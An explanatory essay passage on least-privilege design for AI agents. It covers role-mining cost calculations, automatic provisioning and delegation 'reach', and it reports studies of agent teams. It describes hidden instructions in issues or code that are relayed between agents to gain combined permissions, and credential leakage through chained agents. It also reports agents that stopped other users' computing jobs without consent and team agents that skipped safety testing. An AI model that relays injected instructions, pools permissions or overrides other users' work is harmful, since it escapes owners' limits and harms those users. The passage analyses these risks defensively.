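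A high threshold for making permissions permanent would limit how many unneeded permissions each task holds. In the earlier illustration with four common permissions and 96 rare ones, an average task needed five permissions, and an agent that supported 50 tasks held about 63. If the owner made permanent only the permissions that at least half of all tasks used, the baseline would almost always contain just the four common ones. Because 80% of tasks needed each one, an average task would hold 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 baseline permissions that it didn't need, compared with about 58 if the agent held every permission that any of its 50 tasks needed.

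### How many agents to use

An organisation that prefers separate agents has to decide how many to create. This resembles a role mining problem with tasks in place of users and agents in place of roles, where a task may get permissions it doesn't need but must get all those it does. Unlike a user, who can hold several roles, each task runs in a single agent.

Let k be the number of agents, c the cost of maintaining each one, and f(t) the number of times the organisation does task t. Let a(t) be the agent that does task t and G(a) the permissions that agent a holds. The aim is to minimise

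ck + Σ f(t)(|G(a(t))| − |N(t)|),

where N(t) must lie inside G(a(t)) for every task. The best choice of G(a) is the union of what agent a's tasks need.

Suppose that out of every 100 tasks, the software firm's agents do 70 summaries, 25 repairs and 5 sets of release notes. A summary needs two permissions, a repair needs four and a set of release notes needs three. Together, the three kinds of task need six different permissions. The table counts each unneeded permission once for every task that runs with it.

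| Agents | Division of the work | Total excess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three tasks together | 345 |
| 2 | Summaries and repairs together | 235 |
| 2 | Summaries and release notes together | 145 |
| 2 | Repairs and release notes together | 35 |
| 3 | All three tasks separate | 0 |

A second agent can remove about 90% of the excess if it takes the summaries, which are frequent and need few permissions. A third agent removes the remaining 35 excess permissions. Two agents are therefore the best choice if the firm considers maintaining another agent worse than having 35 excess permissions but better than having 310. A different split between two agents leaves almost seven times as much excess, so the firm has to know how often it does each task and which permissions each task needs.

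A computer can easily compare all 115,975 ways to divide ten kinds of task among agents. With twenty kinds there are about 52 trillion ways, so the organisation would need methods like those of role mining. No algorithm can compensate for errors in the table, however. The rule against missing permissions only protects a task if the organisation has listed everything the task needs, and Noyan's results suggest that such lists would often be incomplete.

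Using many narrow agents also recreates role explosion. If the firm has 25 repositories and uses a separate agent for each task in each repository, it needs 75 agents. If each of 40 employees must also have their own set, it needs 3,000. An administrator would have to create agents for every new repository or employee and remember to delete them later.

### Whether automatic provisioning removes the cost

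Automation can do much of this work. Most of the cost of introducing roles was staff time, whereas Noyan's classifier took about 14 minutes to train on one graphics processor. Noyan suggests using it to create an agent with the right permissions when a task arrives, then shutting the agent down when the task ends. Nobody would then have to maintain a long list of agents, and permissions couldn't accumulate in an agent that existed for only one task.

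People would still have to define the permissions, label examples, and update both when the company's systems or policies changed. Reviewers would no longer have to inspect 3,000 agents, but they would have to check the classifier that decides which permissions each agent gets. As with rules based on attributes, this would be difficult because nobody can read a classifier and list everything it might grant. A mistake in the classifier would also affect every similar task.

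The pool of permissions still exists, because the program that issues credentials must be able to grant whatever any task might need. An attacker who took control of that program could reach everything. In AgentSandbox, the persistent agent still holds the user's entire profile. Leftover permissions can also accumulate in the issuer's limits, where they become available to every agent it creates. However, a small program that follows fixed rules is easier to protect than an agent that reads email from strangers. Automatic provisioning seems to remove most of the clerical work of setting up narrow agents, but not the work of determining what tasks need and checking that those decisions are right.

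### How delegation rebuilds the union

Narrow permissions offer less protection if one agent can get another to act for it. If the summary agent can message the repair agent, an attacker can hide an instruction in an issue, and the summary agent may pass it on as a request to change the code.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, gives a way to measure this. One agent can influence another if they can communicate directly, or if one writes to a resource that the other reads. Parisel counts only links whose possible impact exceeds a threshold that the organisation chooses. An agent's effective reach then includes its own permissions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. If R(a) is the set that contains agent a and all the agents it can influence, its reach is

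E(a) = the union of G(b) over every agent b in R(a).

Suppose the software firm has three agents, one for each task, and counts every possible link.

| Agent | Its own permissions | Reach if agents can't send messages | Reach if all agents can send messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue summaries | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Build repairs | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Release notes | 3 | 3 | 6 |

If the agents can message each other, each one can reach the same six permissions that the original shared account needed. Even without messages, the repair agent can influence the release-notes agent, which reads the code before writing to the public website. An attacker who controlled the repair agent could leave an instruction in the code for the release-notes agent to follow.

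Parisel treats E(a) as a cautious measure of exposure. Influenced agents won't necessarily obey, and an agent trained to distrust such requests might refuse them. But an audit that examined each agent separately would find no excess permissions.

Agents can also combine permissions that seem safe separately. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, give an example from Android phones, where one app can read a user's email credentials and another can use the internet. If the first app passes the credentials to the second, the two can leak them, which neither could do alone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), likewise warns that groups of agents may gain capabilities that no single agent has and nobody approved.

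The intersection rule prevents one agent from borrowing another's authority, but it makes narrow agents almost useless to each other. The summary and repair agents share only the right to read issues, so if the summary agent passed on a legitimate request for a repair, the repair agent couldn't carry it out. The firm could instead check each action against the user's original request, allowing a repair the user had asked for and refusing one that came from a hidden instruction. But it would need to know N(t) for everything the agents do together, which is harder to predict than N(t) for one agent.

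Elastic least privilege addresses part of the problem by making agents that work for the same owner share a budget and a record of what their session has touched. One agent therefore can't read private data and have another publish it if that would complete a forbidden combination. Parkinson and colleagues leave open how this would work between agents with different owners. Surapani and colleagues list limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

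### What groups of agents do with divided work

Dividing work among agents can also reduce its quality. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

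With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, on a second task, which was to build a news recommender. A model's gap on one task was therefore a poor predictor of its gap on the other.

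In the sepsis task, team members were less likely to test the finished program, and when they noticed a danger they often treated it as somebody else's responsibility. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and put one programmer in charge of the safety of the whole system.

Srinivasan and colleagues varied the agents' responsibilities, reviews and communication, but not their permissions. All nine agents shared one workspace, and all eight programmers could edit files. The safety lead was told to fix problems in any part of the project, which it already had the tools to do. If each programmer could edit only its own part, a programmer that noticed a fault elsewhere couldn't fix it. The safety lead would then need permission to edit every part, so one agent would again hold the combined editing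 permissions.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) divided agents by user instead of by task. In 77 scenarios where users competed for something scarce, it compared one agent that served everyone with teams in which each user had their own agent. In one group of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result and the teams 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. In larger teams, fewer of the agents did anything.

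Better instructions can close this gap. In a simulated clinic, they raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

Some of the remedies changed what agents could do, although the main comparison did not test narrow permissions against broad ones. In the computing scenarios, adding a lead agent improved the results whether the lead alone could change jobs or only gave advice. In scenarios where agents placed a group order or booking, Paliskara and colleagues reran cases in which the team had ignored one user's request. Allowing only a lead to complete the purchase helped no more than trying again. With Opus 5, agents honoured the request in 47.4% of reruns with the restriction and 45.5% without it. Blocking the purchase until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73.1%.

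In the computing scenarios, any agent could stop or shrink another user's jobs, and the GPT and Qwen agents did so without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Limiting each agent to its own user's jobs would have prevented this. But runs with such interference usually achieved more in total than runs of the same scenario without it, so the limit might have protected individual users while reducing the group's total.
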